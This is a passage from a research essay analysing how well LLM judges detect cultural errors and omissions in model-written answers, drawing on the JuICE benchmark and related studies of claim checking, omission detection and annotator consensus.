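This case is less clear than *han*. The paper says at one point that such desserts do not exist in Korea, which would make the statement false and the error a cultural inaccuracy. But the benchmark classes the error as incoherence, which fits the paper's other explanation, that the combination isn't part of any recognisable Korean dessert practice. The word "sometimes" makes the case harder to decide, because a few bakeries selling black garlic ice cream would make the statement true, though it could still mislead readers about what Koreans eat.

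### Checking an answer against a norm

Both examples come from a test of whether older methods would have caught the benchmark's errors. One of these methods, norm entailment, comes from *CultureBank*, and the team tested it on the 210 answers whose prompts came from that collection. Gemini 3.1 Pro judged whether each answer entailed the norm behind its prompt.

Of the 210 answers, 98 passed and 112 failed. The passing answers still averaged 6.08 marked errors, compared with 8.63 for the failing ones, a statistically significant but small difference. The published test statistic implies that a randomly chosen failing answer has more errors than a randomly chosen passing one about 58% of the time, counting ties as half. A useless check would give 50%. In the English answers about South Korea and the United States, the failing answers didn't have more errors than the passing ones.

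The figure of 6.08 slightly overstates the method's failures because it includes errors in grammar and wording, which norm checks aren't designed to catch. If about 40% of the errors are thick, as in the whole benchmark, each passing answer contains two or three thick errors, which is still a lot for an answer that has passed a cultural test.

Part of the problem is that if a norm follows from an answer, it still follows after the writer adds another sentence. A new mistake therefore can't turn a pass into a fail unless it makes the judge doubt that the answer supports the norm. Longer answers have more room for mistakes but also more chances to satisfy the norm. Norms are also general, as the black garlic example shows. Many desserts that nobody in Korea makes would fit the idea that garlic can be sweet.

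### Checking claims one at a time

The team also adapted claim verification from *CaLMQA*. Stories contain few explicit claims about a country, so Gemma 4 31B listed what each sentence implied. In one example from its prompt, a character hurries downstairs to a breakfast of paratha and lentil soup. This implies, among other things, that paratha is a common breakfast in Bangladesh and that houses there often have more than one storey. Gemma then looked for support in Wikipedia articles about the country or in Google results, and the team counted every unsupported claim as an error.

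| Evidence | Unsupported claims, out of 15,134 | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 11,052 | 0.17 | 0.24 | 0.20 |
| Google Search | 2,958 | 0.20 | 0.09 | 0.12 |

Wikipedia didn't support nearly three quarters of the claims, often because its articles don't go into such detail. Google supported about four fifths of them, so the check based on Google flagged few errors.

The precision figures are worse than they look, because flagging sentences at random would give a precision of about 0.18. Judging by the published counts, the team seems to have scored whole sentences. If so, neither version was much better than chance at choosing which sentences to flag.

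In 2,122 sentences, Google results supported a claim inside a passage that readers had marked as culturally wrong. Gemma found claims in only 9,957 sentences, so at least 21% of sentences with a supported claim contained such an error. The rate for sentences with an unsupported claim was about 20%, so sentences with a supported claim were no less likely to contain an error.

We can't assume that all 2,122 cases are true facts used in the wrong way, because some web pages support false claims, and a passage can contain a true claim beside an unrelated mistake. The team describes the *han* example as representative but doesn't count similar cases.

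Claim verification is bound to miss errors like the misuse of *han*, because it checks each claim separately and ignores how the claims relate. The definition of *han* is true, and Koreans do mourn at funerals, but the answer connects the two facts wrongly. Gemma also found no claims in about 70% of the sentences, so the method couldn't flag any errors in them.

Better extraction might help. If Gemma had extracted the claim that Koreans use *han* mainly for funeral grief, a search might well have contradicted it. But to extract that claim, Gemma would have had to detect that the passage narrows the word's meaning, which is most of what it takes to find the error.

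### Do models lack the knowledge or fail to use it?

Both methods supply outside knowledge, which helps most if models lack it. Bhagat and colleagues tested whether models already have this knowledge. 108 annotators from 71 cities, towns and villages in India read 540 stories by six models and found errors in 88% of them. GPT-4.1 then turned the errors into questions that made sense without the story, and 61 people checked and corrected the questions.

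For example, in one story the statue of Paona Brajabashi stands at the Polo Ground, and the question is where in Manipur the statue stands. In another, people serve *pakhala*, a dish of fermented rice, at an Odia wedding, and the question is which of three dishes people do not usually serve at wedding feasts.

Bhagat and colleagues conclude that the six models made most of their errors because they failed to apply knowledge they have. On average, the models correctly answered 77% of the 568 English questions and 60% of the 1,115 questions in Indian languages. In English, each model correctly answered between 71% and 87% of the questions about its own mistakes, which it should have done badly on if ignorance had caused most of the errors.

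That conclusion is reasonable for English, though more so for some models than others. The paper reports that models' accuracy on their own mistakes is within five points of their accuracy on the full set, but Gemini 2.5 Pro fell from 86.3% to 78.0%. The conclusion is weaker for the Indian languages, where Aya 32B correctly answered only 36.5% of the questions about its own mistakes, so it evidently lacked much of the knowledge.

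About 43% of the English questions were multiple choice or true-or-false, but correcting for guesses would lower the average by only about five points if the multiple-choice questions had three options each. A bigger limitation is that some errors are harder to turn into good questions. The location of a statue has one correct answer, but a question about a cliché might show two sentences and ask which is the cliché, which tells the model what kind of fault to look for. The results therefore apply best to factual errors, and less well to errors like narrowing the meaning of *han*.

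Yuan, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Culture-Aware Machine Translation in Large Language Models*, found a similar split when models translated sentences from novels. They asked seven models to choose the right translation for culture-specific items, such as words for local instruments, food and customs. Models translated a sentence better if they had chosen correctly for every such item in it. Qwen2.5 72B, for instance, averaged 5.11 out of 7 for accuracy in context on those sentences and 4.52 on the others. That difference probably overstates the benefit of knowledge, since sentences with familiar items may be easier in other ways too. Some translations were also poor even though the model had picked the right wording when asked.

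*Hard to Translate, Harder to Detect* suggests that a model can answer a question about a cultural item correctly but fail a task that requires the same knowledge, because the question already identifies the item. This could also be why models chose correct answers about Igbo culture much more often than they could explain them. A judge reading a long story has to find the relevant items itself.

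The clearest evidence that models fail to apply what they know comes from a much simpler convention, the unit used for temperature. In *LLMs Infer Cultural Context but Fail to Apply It When Responding*, Miao, Zhu and Shwartz (2026) wrote conversations in which a user hints at their home country, for instance by mentioning a French shop, and then asks about the temperature in a picture. With two hints, models identified the country almost perfectly but still often answered in the wrong unit. The best models closed this gap when instructed to work out the user's background before answering, so they almost certainly knew already that France uses Celsius.

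*Localized Cultural Knowledge is Conserved and Controllable in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models answered questions about local culture better when the prompt gave the cultural context. Putting a single culturally relevant word before the question greatly reduced the difference between prompts with and without that context. Judges in *JuICE* already have this kind of cue because the user's request specifies the country, but they have no hint about which detail to think about.

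A prompt can also override a model's knowledge. When Arif and colleagues put a false norm for a country in the prompt, the share of answers that matched local custom fell by 32 to 47 percentage points, even where the models had answered correctly from the country's name alone. Blocking the false norm inside the model restored the correct answer in most cases, so the knowledge was still there.

This might affect judges too. The story that calls jasmine "typically a harbinger of peace" presents a false norm as common knowledge, and a judge might accept it. However, Arif and colleagues put their false norms in the prompt as information, not in a text for the model to criticise. The judges in *Judging Against the Reference* also often relied on their training over a false reference answer. It's therefore unclear how often a confident sentence misleads a judge.

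Even recent models lack some cultural knowledge. *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (2026) compared estimates by four models with people's ratings of 150 everyday situations in 90 societies. On average, the models estimated the differences between societies at less than half their measured size. For many situations, they were also poor at identifying which societies found the behaviour more acceptable. One of the four was Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best judge in *JuICE*. A judge that underestimates how much societies differ may be less likely to flag a coffee shop in Bangladesh as a cultural error.

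Almost all of this evidence is about models answering questions, writing or translating. To test judges directly, researchers could ask a judge about the knowledge behind each thick error it missed, such as what a sudden smell of jasmine suggests in Java. Correct answers would suggest that the judge had the knowledge but failed to apply it. *JuICE* does not report such a test. The closest available evidence is the Korean experiment with corrupted answers, in which two judges overlooked many errors that they could recognise in a side-by-side comparison.

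### Does the language make the difference?

A judge might have the knowledge but use it less effectively in some languages. Averaged over 14 judges in *JuICE*, recall of thick errors was higher for English answers than for local-language answers in all three Asian countries. The difference was 7.1 points for Indonesia and 4.9 for Bangladesh. For thin errors, it was only 3.2 points for Indonesia and almost zero for Bangladesh.

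These figures come from different texts with different mistakes. Answers in Korean, Indonesian and Bengali contained relatively more language errors, including unnatural phrasing and the wrong tone, while English answers contained relatively more errors about culture. Some of the English advantage may come from this difference in error types.

*The Masked Advantage* (2026) separates general language skill from access to cultural knowledge, using about 80 models and 13 locales. Suppose a model scores 15 points lower in Korean than in English on questions unrelated to culture, but only 5 points lower on questions about Korean culture. Using Korean then gives the model a 10-point advantage in access to Korean cultural knowledge, after accounting for its weaker general ability in Korean. The study found a similar advantage for local languages in nearly all settings, although models' weaker skills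 in those languages often hid it.

The English advantage in *JuICE* is larger for thick errors than for thin ones, so there is no sign here of a hidden local-language advantage in judges. If there were one, the English advantage should shrink for errors that need more cultural knowledge. The comparison is loose, because many thin errors are about culture and some thick ones are about language.

Other studies also suggest that changing the language has limited or inconsistent effects. In the study of everyday norms, prompting in local languages made the models' estimates only modestly more accurate. *The "Knowledge-Behavior Gap" in Cultural Taboo Safety of Large Language Models* (2026) tested models in English, Chinese and Spanish on questions about taboos. GPT-4o mini did worst in English, and Qwen3 8B in Spanish.

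The American answers are the best reason to doubt that language is the main cause. They are in English and about a country that English text covers extensively, so if unfamiliar languages or cultures were the whole problem, judges should have found as large a share of thick errors as of thin ones. Judges still found a smaller share of the thick ones. Average F1 was also lowest for the American answers, at 0.21, compared with 0.42 for the Bengali ones, partly because the American answers contain few of the simple language mistakes that judges find most easily.

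Models built for a particular region did not do better than general-purpose models. On Korean answers, the Korean models EXAONE 4.5 33B and A.X 4.0 Light had F1 scores of 0.24 and 0.18, while Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 both scored 0.48. On Indonesian answers, SEA-LION 32B and Sahabat-AI 9B scored 0.26 and 0.15, while GPT-5.5 scored 0.47.

A fairer comparison is with general models of similar size. Gemma 4 31B scored 0.40 on the Korean answers, well above EXAONE. SEA-LION, which is based on a Qwen model, scored almost the same on Indonesian answers as Qwen3 30B (0.263 and 0.260), so its regional training gave it no visible advantage as a judge. It may still know more about Indonesia, because these scores cover every kind of error, and marking the right words in a long answer also depends on following instructions closely, which a regional model may do less well.

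### Do judges share the writer's blind spots?

The model that writes a story and the model that judges it may also make the same mistake, because developers train language models on similar text in similar ways. If the first model sets a story in a coffee shop because that setting is common in its training text, the judge may accept the choice for the same reason.

Outside culture, there is good evidence that models share mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared models' answers to multiple-choice questions from two public leaderboards. On one leaderboard, when two models were both wrong, they picked the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random choice. More accurate models had more mistakes in common, even when they came from different companies. They also used one model's answers to mark another's. This method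 counted shared wrong answers as correct, which inflated the scores of models weaker than the one used for marking.

Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, studied judges choosing the better of two answers. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were right 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56. To express what this costs, the researchers calculate how many independent judges a group is worth:

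effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

Here n is the number of judges and ρ is the average correlation between their errors. For these three judges, the result is 3 / (1 + 2 × 0.56), or about 1.4. Asking all three gives a developer less independent evidence than two unrelated judges would.

Shared training is one possible cause. Another is that some questions may be hard for every judge, but when Hossain and colleagues adjusted for how difficult weaker judges had found each item on this test, the correlation between leading models barely changed. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that language models and a cheaper type of judge also tend to make the same errors. It lists shared training as one of several possible explanations, but its data are not enough to distinguish between them.

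None of these three studies concerns culture. In *Cultural Authenticity*, MacMurray van Liemt, Davani and colleagues (2026) measure shared cultural errors, but in descriptions of a culture rather than in judgments. They took survey answers from nine countries about what people considered most important in their culture and sorted them into 11 themes, such as cuisine and architecture. They then compared the mix of themes with the mix in descriptions by Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Haiku. The errors of any two models correlated at about 0.97.

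This number is less alarming than it sounds, because the researchers measured each model's error by subtracting the same human figures. Architecture and physical spaces made up 45% of the human mentions on average. A model that covered all 11 themes equally would give that theme 9%, which is 36 points too low. Any two models that did this would have nearly identical errors, whatever their training. The three models tended to cover everything about equally, as an encyclopedia might. They share that fault, but it is little evidence of whether they would all miss the same mistake in a story. Theme by theme, the average correlation was lower, at 0.82, and for events it was only 0.35.

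None of these studies shows whether judges share more blind spots for thick errors than for thin ones. Unless they do, shared blind spots can't explain the gap between the two.

The data in *JuICE* could help answer this, because both the answers and the judgments came from Google, OpenAI and Qwen models. If GPT-5.5 missed more thick errors in answers by GPT-5 mini than in answers by Gemini, and the Gemini judges showed the reverse, related models would seem to share cultural blind spots. Finding no difference would be harder to interpret, because Hossain and colleagues found that leading judges from different companies shared errors about as much as judges from the same company. Using a judge from another company may therefore not remove the blind spot.

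## Missing context and the difficulty of detecting absence

In *JuICE*, judges detect missingness less often than any other category with published recall, and even the best of the six leading judges misses more than two thirds of the cases. One explanation is that a judge works from the text it is given, and missing context leaves nothing in that text to flag.

1. A judge finds errors by looking for text that it can point to as wrong.
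2. An omission leaves no such text.
3. To notice an omission, a judge must therefore first form an expectation of what belongs in the answer.
4. For cultural context, that expectation is local, and mostly nobody has written it down.

If this is right, telling a judge to look harder should do little, and giving it the expectation should help a lot.

The prompt in *JuICE* makes the problem worse. The judge has to mark faulty words, so it can report an omission only by marking text that is there, such as the word "soda" or an incomplete list of religions. This requirement can't be the whole reason judges miss omissions, since recall was also very low in the simpler sentence test, although that test also directs the judge to a single sentence.

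The native readers had to highlight words as well, so the benchmark probably contains mostly omissions that leave some trace in the text. If a story about a football night never mentions food or drink, a reader may feel that something is missing but not know what to highlight. Judges could be even worse at catching omissions like this than the published recall suggests.

### Finding deleted lines

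*AbsenceBench* (Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models could identify missing text in tasks that didn't require cultural knowledge. Each of 14 models received a document and a copy with about a tenth of its lines deleted, and was asked for the missing lines. The documents were poems, sequences of numbers and changes to computer code. Both versions were in the prompt, so a short program could have found the missing lines by comparing them.

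The best model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, reached an F1 of 71%, and GPT-4o reached 42%. The team then had three of the models find lines from Harry Potter inserted into the poems and the code. F1 was close to 99.5% for the poems and at least 86% for the code. On average, the models scored about 57 points higher on insertions than on deletions. Part of that difference may be because a line from Harry Potter stands out in a poem.

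These scores are from 2025 models, and current ones may do much better at such a mechanical task. Fu and colleagues point out that even a model that solved the task might not handle omissions well in ordinary use, where it has no complete version for comparison.

The researchers suggest that the cause is attention, the mechanism by which a language model draws on other parts of a text as it processes each part. A deleted line leaves no position in the text for the model to attend to. To test this explanation, they put a marker reading "missing line" wherever they had deleted something. F1 rose from 67% to 83% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from 36% to 52% for GPT-4.1 mini, and from 40% to 62% for Llama 4 Maverick. A row of underscores also helped, though less.

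The marker shows the model where every gap is, which would help a human proofreader too. The experiment is therefore good evidence that locating the gap is much of the difficulty, but weaker evidence that attention is the cause. The deleted line was also still in the original document, so the model could attend to it there, but it had to notice that the line was missing from the copy.

Models also did worse when fewer lines were missing. Fu and colleagues suggest that a long gap lets a model keep copying from the original until it reaches a line that survived, while scattered gaps keep interrupting the copying. A cultural answer that lacks one important detail is probably closer to the harder case, where little is missing.

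### Missing facts in clinical notes

Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, studied omissions of meaning in medical notes. AI scribes listen to a medical consultation and draft the doctor's note, which a judge can then compare with the transcript. The team built 500 pairs of notes, each containing one clean note. In 298 pairs, the other note lacked a fact from the transcript, such as an allergy, and in the remaining 202 it contained an added or altered statement.

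They tested eight judge designs, covering every combination of three choices. The judge checked only whether the transcript supported the note, or also whether the note was complete. It answered yes or no, or gave a score from 0 to 10. They asked it once, or asked it eight times and combined the answers.

The main measure, paired discrimination, is how often a judge rates the flawed note lower than its clean counterpart. A tie counts as half, so guessing gives 0.5. The eight designs scored 0.79 to 0.94 on added or altered content, but only 0.50 to 0.63 on omissions.

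All eight designs used the same GPT model, which answered without reasoning first. The team repeated two of them with Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best judge in *JuICE*, and found the same pattern. With the better of the two designs, Gemini scored 0.96 on added or altered content and 0.68 on omissions.

Paired discrimination overstates how well a judge would perform in a hospital, where each note comes without a clean copy to compare it with. The table shows how often some of the methods flagged single notes.

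| Method | Notes with an omission flagged | Clean notes flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Check support and completeness, yes or no, eight times | 42.3% | 32.1% |
| Check support and completeness, score, eight times | 8.3% | 6.5% |
| List the facts, grade their importance, check each one | 24.6% | 2.7% |
| List and check the facts within one long answer | 36.9% | 6.2% |

The first two rows show ordinary judges. Asking judges to check for completeness as well as support made them flag more notes, both complete and incomplete, while asking for a score made them flag fewer of both. Using eight votes worked slightly better than using one. None of these changes enabled a judge to reliably tell incomplete notes from complete ones.

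Rewording the prompt also failed, with one partial exception. One judge's original prompt included a statement that omissions were not errors. Deleting it didn't help, but adding an instruction to report important omissions raised detection from 13% to 26% without increasing false alarms. The judge still flagged 12% of clean notes, and its paired discrimination was only 0.56.

### Listing what should be there

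The methods in the last two rows of the table use a different procedure. In the 24.6% method, a model that hasn't seen the note lists the important facts in the transcript, usually just under 40. Another model removes weak entries and grades the rest by importance. The judge then checks whether each fact is in the note, and the system flags the note if a critical fact is absent. The judge therefore answers specific questions, such as "Does the note record the penicillin allergy?", instead of the general question "Is anything missing?"

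The 36.9% method came from software that repeatedly rewrites a prompt and keeps the versions that score better. The winning prompt was an instruction to list the facts and then check them one by one. It worked poorly until the team let the judge write out its reasoning, presumably because a very short answer can't fit a long list and the checks.

The study also separated the effect of having a list from the effect of checking each entry. On a smaller set of pairs, an ordinary judge had a paired discrimination of 0.57 on omissions. This rose to 0.63 when the judge received the list but still gave one overall score. A simpler version of the listing method, which checked every fact separately, reached 0.79. The list alone therefore accounts for about 0.06 of the 0.22 improvement. Letting the ordinary judge reason more, without a list, raised its score to 0.67, so part of the weakness in the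 main experiment came from making judges answer immediately.

These results warrant caution. Fox and colleagues build evaluation tools commercially and designed the 24.6% method themselves. They also built their benchmark by listing facts from transcripts, which could favour a judge that does the same. However, a simple fact-checking recipe with unrelated prompts had about the same paired discrimination. Both listing methods still missed most of the notes with omissions. Among 261 notes from commercial scribes, they flagged 22% and 44% of those in which earlier checks had found no errors. Some of those flags were probably correct, since real notes leave out more than the constructed ones did.

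People may not share this weakness. Fox and colleagues cite a study by Biro and colleagues in which physicians reviewed AI-drafted messages to patients. The physicians caught about a quarter to a third of the planted omissions, and about the same share of the other errors. They did not have the source document, so they relied on their own sense of what such a message should contain. This fits the idea that noticing an absence requires expecting something to be there, although the task was different and the physicians missed most errors of both kinds.

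### What should a story set in Dhaka contain?

These experiments all provided something to compare the text with. In *AbsenceBench*, the prompt contained the complete document, and in the clinical study, the transcript contained every fact that the note could be missing. A request for a story set in Dhaka contains little more than the name of the city, so the judge has to supply everything else.

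Language alone doesn't seem to prevent a judge from detecting omissions. In *Beyond Omission*, Roy (2026) had models answer 157 practical requests in English, Bengali and a mixture of the two. Roy listed the points each answer had to include before any model answered. For instance, if a user's files have strange extensions and won't open, the answer must say to disconnect the computer from the network. GPT-5.4 then judged each point. A native Bengali speaker checked 81 important points and agreed with GPT-5.4 in 79 cases on whether the answer had omitted the point.

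This evidence comes from only one reviewer, and Roy chose the sample partly based on the judge's own verdicts. Still, it suggests that a judge can detect omissions in Bengali when the task determines what a response must include. Any competent adviser would tell the user to disconnect the computer, whereas a good story set in Dhaka doesn't have to include any particular detail of the city.

Roy's results also show a limit of checking only whether an answer mentions a point. The models almost never left out an important point entirely in any language, so counting omissions showed no difference between English and Bengali. But two of the three models handled the points worse in Bengali, for example by giving incomplete or wrong advice. A cultural checklist could fail in the same way, since an answer about Korean funerals that misuses *han* would still pass a check for whether it mentions *han*.

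Deciding which omissions matter is hard even with a transcript. In Fox and colleagues' study, two models grading the importance of the same details agreed with a kappa of 0.18, while a different pair using a written rubric reached 0.66. When the team let the 24.6% method flag secondary facts as well as critical ones, it caught 59% of the notes with omissions but also flagged 36% of the clean notes, because a good note can leave secondary facts out. Most cultural details in a story are like these facts, in that including one may improve the story but the story can be fine without it.

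### A football night in Seoul

The clinical study used only English-language consultations and did not test cultural context, so applying its method to culture is an inference. A useful test case is the *JuICE* story in which a character holds a soda in a Seoul sports bar. The list below is a possible start on what Korean readers expect of such a night. Only the chicken and beer come from *JuICE*, and the other entries are illustrations.

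| Expectation | Where it helps | Where it misleads |
|---|---|---|
| People share fried chicken and beer | Everyone in a packed bar drinks soda for no apparent reason | The character is driving home, is under age or doesn't drink |
| Fans wear red and chant the country's name | The national team is playing, and the crowd is silent and dressed for the office | Two clubs are playing, and red is the other side's colour |
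| The match is on late at night or before dawn | The match is an evening game in Europe, but the sun is shining in Seoul | The match is in Seoul |
| Younger people pour drinks for their elders with two hands | A new employee is out with the head of the department | The characters are old school friends |

The list would help by reminding the judge of *chimaek* when it has learned about the custom but doesn't recall it while reading. The previous section gave evidence that models often fail to use what they have learned. The list would help much less if the judge had to write it and had never learned the custom.

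But every entry depends on the situation, so a judge that treated the entries as requirements would reject good stories, and more of them as the list grew. If each of the four expectations were met in 80% of good stories, independently of the others, only about 41% (0.8⁴) of good stories would meet all four, and the judge would wrongly flag the other 59%. The same problem occurred in the clinical study, where the simple fact-checking recipe checked about 62 facts per consultation and flagged a note if any fact was not fully covered. It flagged 98.7% of clean notes.

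Using such a judge in training would do more damage. A model rewarded for meeting the list would learn to put chicken, beer and red shirts into every story about Korean football. Each story might be plausible alone, like each bearded man in the images of Pakistan, but together they would form a stereotype. The list would also tend to contain the best-known customs, since those are the easiest to think of. The African readers in Ochieng and colleagues' study objected to cultural details forced into generic stories, so a checklist could replace missingness with another thick error.

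A list of questions would probably be safer than a list of required items. The questions could cover who is playing, what time it is in Seoul, what people are eating and drinking, and how old the characters are relative to each other. The judge would answer them from the story, then check whether a Korean reader would find any of the answers odd. For the soda, the answer would be that someone is drinking it in a sports bar during a big match for no stated reason. The judge could then cite words in the story and assess whether the details fit together. It would still need information about what Koreans usually drink there, and would have to accept a designated driver as a good reason for a soda.

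Questions might also reveal a story that is generic throughout. Every story leaves things out, so one unanswered question means little. A story that answers none of them could be set in almost any city, which is close to what *JuICE* means by missingness.

Listing should work better for practical advice than for stories, since a visitor's question limits what a useful answer can leave out. It should work best where an official list exists, as with Indonesia's six recognised religions. Researchers could test this by adapting the clinical experiment. They would take answers that native readers accept, delete one detail from each, and keep the pairs in which new readers find the shortened answer incomplete. Judges would then assess both versions, with and without a list of questions. The test should also include good answers that depart from custom for a reason, such as a story about the designated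 driver, to show whether the list makes the judge enforce a stereotype.

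## Who decides what counts as a cultural error

A test for missing context needs readers who agree that something is missing, but native readers often disagree. In the American part of *JuICE*, a second reader accepted only 64% of the errors the first had marked. Because the readers' verdicts are treated as the right answers, the finding that automated judges miss thick errors depends on who the readers were and how the team settled their disagreements.

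### What the consensus rule removes

*JuICE* keeps an error only if everyone who validates it agrees. Second readers rejected about 24% of the human-found errors, which is between 560 and 1,120 rejections, depending on whether the published average per answer counts one reader's marks or both.

| Language of the answers | Accepted by the second reader | Thick share of human-found errors | Share the finder rated minor |
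|---|---|---|---|
| English (United States) | 64% | 69.7% | 49% |
| Indonesian | 72% | 44.8% | 34% |
| Korean | 79% | 48.1% | 25% |
| Bengali | 87% | 36.1% | 17% |

Readers agreed least in the American setting, where thick errors are most common, and most in the Bengali setting, where they are rarest. The rule may therefore remove more thick errors than thin ones. For example, if readers accepted 85% of thin errors and 65% of thick ones, validation would reduce the share of thick errors in an evenly split list from 50% to 43%.

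But the last column fits the pattern better. American readers rated about half of their own marks as minor, and a second reader may be reluctant to call a small oddity in grammar or culture an error. The English answers about the Asian countries are also inconclusive. They contain relatively more cultural errors than the local-language answers, yet acceptance was lower in English only for Bangladesh (73%). For South Korea and Indonesia it was two to five points higher. Acceptance rates by category would help, but the paper reports them only by setting.

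The second reader could correct the first reader's explanation, so an error such as the jasmine one could survive without being obvious to both. The rule removes objections that one reader could not convince the other to accept. Some of these are slips or private tastes, and the benchmark is better without them. Others depend on a region, religion or generation that the second reader doesn't share, or on a feeling that the first reader couldn't put into words. These are probably among the thickest errors, and the rule cannot distinguish them from private taste. It also lowers judges' precision somewhat, because flagging a passage that one reader marked and the other defended counts as a false alarm.

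A consensus rule can make a culture look more unanimous than it is. *ScopeBench* (2026) tests whether models know which norms are specific to a culture and which are universal. Three annotators voted on each norm's label, and the team kept only the norms whose label at least two of them accepted. The votes were unanimous for 97.44% of the 3,323 remaining norms, but that percentage doesn't show how often annotators disagreed before the others were discarded. The team released the individual votes and marked the 85 split norms, so other researchers can treat those differently.

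The readers in *JuICE* also had a lot in common. The team recruited the 44 readers mainly through universities and Prolific, a platform for finding study participants. Of the ten Korean readers, eight were 24 or younger and nine were women. Nobody from the three Asian countries was 45 or older. Of the 14 Bangladeshi readers, 13 were men. A man also read every answer the one woman read, so an error that only she noticed could not enter the benchmark without a man's approval. Readers also had to be proficient in English, which probably excluded many Bangladeshis and Indonesians.

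The team acknowledges that its list may overrepresent what younger and more educated speakers notice. High agreement between two such readers doesn't show that other people in their country would agree. Two male students in Dhaka might both accept a description of wedding preparations that an older woman who has organised several weddings would find absurd.

Even the best automated judge missed more than half of the errors that one native reader had found and another had accepted, so the judges failed to match those readers however one defines an error. But this result covers only the errors that young, educated locals notice and can explain to each other.

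### Facts, viewpoints or interpretations?

On one view, an answer contains a cultural error if it violates a community's shared expectations, whatever any individual member thinks of it. Koreans, for example, share expectations about funerals, much as they share expectations about word order. Anthropologists formalize this idea as cultural consensus theory, which *Carefully Considering Culture* (Pothugunta and Lalor, 2026) applies to language models.

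The method starts with many people's answers to the same questions. It calculates how strongly each pair of people's answers correlate, then finds the pattern that explains the most agreement (the first eigenvector of the table of correlations). People who follow this pattern closely get a high "competence" score, and the consensus answer is an average that gives them more weight. The method also tests whether a consensus exists. Each pattern has an eigenvalue, which measures how much of the agreement it explains. By convention, a group shares one culture if the first eigenvalue is more than three times the second. *Training-Free Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models via Persona Disagreement* (2026) also uses this threshold. Researchers could apply the method to cultural errors by having all ten Korean readers mark the same 30 answers. In *JuICE*, each answer had only two readers.

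"Competence" here means closeness to the majority, and Pothugunta and Lalor warn that this is not the same as better knowledge. An Indonesian Catholic who notices that a list of religions omits Catholics might score low if most readers overlook it. The test for a shared culture doesn't protect minorities either. Suppose 90 people give one set of answers and ten give exactly the opposite. A single pattern explains all the answers, with the ten at its negative end, so the group passes as one culture. The formula in *Carefully Considering Culture* ignores the sign, so even the ten dissenters receive full competence scores.

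A defender of shared expectations can reply that the standard is what members would accept on reflection, whatever most of them say at first. Many people defer to their elders about funerals, and a reader who didn't notice that Catholics were missing would probably accept the correction. This reply works well only where a community agrees on whom to ask.

Such disputes support a second view, that errors are always relative to some group within the culture. Oh and colleagues cite ChatGPT framing gun control in terms of individual liberty. That framing is distinctly American, but many Americans put public safety first, so one American reader may find the answer natural and another slanted. Oh and colleagues also object to measures such as F1 because they assume a single correct answer and penalise valid variation. On this view, a benchmark should report how well a judge agrees with each group.

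Groups can be divided endlessly. Splitting ten readers by sex, two age bands and two regions gives eight groups of about one person each. With one reader per group, as with the single linguist in the Igbo study, it is hard to distinguish a cultural error from a personal preference. In *Culture is Not Trivia*, Zhou, Bamman and Bleaman (2025) offer localisation as a practical answer. The developer specifies the product and its audience, then tests with that audience. For a health chatbot, differences in medical literacy may matter more than nationality. A defined audience gives the developer a reason to stop dividing, but this approach helps less with a story for the general public.

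A third view is that "error" is the wrong word and that evaluators should record interpretations instead. Zhou and colleagues describe culture as something people do and argue that it has no single ground truth. In one of their examples, a Latina student at an American high school asks another a question in Spanish, and the other tells her not to, because "your Spanish ain't all that". They are fighting about whether the first girl's Spanish makes her authentically Mexican, so an annotator who marked it as right or wrong would be taking a side. For similar reasons, AlKhamissi and colleagues want benchmarks to map controversies and keep several ground truths, along with the annotators' reasons.

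But some answers are wrong. The Indonesian word for "soybean" is a mistake for soy milk, not an alternative interpretation of it. Raters make mistakes too. *Beyond Cultural Knowledge* (2026) had people rate answers to Arabic questions for cultural appropriateness, then examined the 50 answers on which they disagreed most. One answer, to a question about the right age to let a daughter live with her boyfriend, received ratings of 1, 1 and 5 on a five-point scale. The rater who gave the 5 had written a reason that contradicted it, so recording that rating as a different interpretation would preserve a mistake.

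People who hold the third view can answer that a benchmark should record judgments first and decide later which ones identify errors. If it keeps every vote and reason, a developer can discard the slips, count unanimous objections as errors, and decide openly what to do with the rest. This is sensible, but anyone who gives this answer accepts that errors exist, so the third view becomes a proposal about what data to keep. The second view seems the most accurate for thick errors, since what people notice depends so much on where, when and how they grew up. The first is adequate for thin errors, and for thick ones that a varied panel of readers would accept as errors.

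Most benchmarks rely on the first view without testing it. AlKhamissi and colleagues examined 20 hand-picked benchmarks and found six recurring faults. The table shows how many benchmarks they marked for each fault, and whether each fault also applies to *JuICE*, which was not among the 20.

| Fault | Benchmarks marked | Same fault here? |
|---|---|---|
| Material from platforms with mostly Western, urban users | 20 | Partly, since the advice prompts come from TikTok and Reddit comments |
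| Countries treated as cultures | 6 | Yes |
| A few annotators stand for a whole group | 16 | Yes, 10 to 14 per country |
| Moral questions reduced to survey scales | 7 | No |
| Consensus assumed where people disagree | 6 | Yes, through the validation rule |
| Questions stripped of context | 4 | Mostly no |

These counts are approximate. The paper's table has 21 rows, and the paper sometimes criticizes a benchmark in the text that it marks as acceptable in the table. The overall pattern is still believable, partly because researchers admit much of it themselves. Of the 57 papers on culture and language models that Zhou and colleagues surveyed, 36% used nationality to define a culture and 28% acknowledged that their categories were too coarse to capture variation within a group.

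### The Korean who orders a soda

These questions matter most for characters who are unusual in their own culture. The objection to the soda in the Seoul sports bar passed validation even though, according to its own explanation, someone could drink soda there. Some Koreans don't drink alcohol, and a story may be about one of them.

Zhou and colleagues distinguish a habit from people's awareness of it. Some Americans in the Midwest call a fizzy drink "pop", and Americans elsewhere also know that Midwesterners say "pop". Such awareness can be outdated. People still describe "authentic" Pittsburghers in terms that come from the city's industrial working class, though many residents now work in health care or higher education. Zhou and colleagues go too far in concluding that datasets compiled from online discussion of cultures can only teach a model stereotypes, because a widely known habit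 may also be a real one. But their distinction also applies to native readers. A Korean who objects to the soda may be reporting what people drink at matches or how Koreans picture a match, and the explanation doesn't show which.

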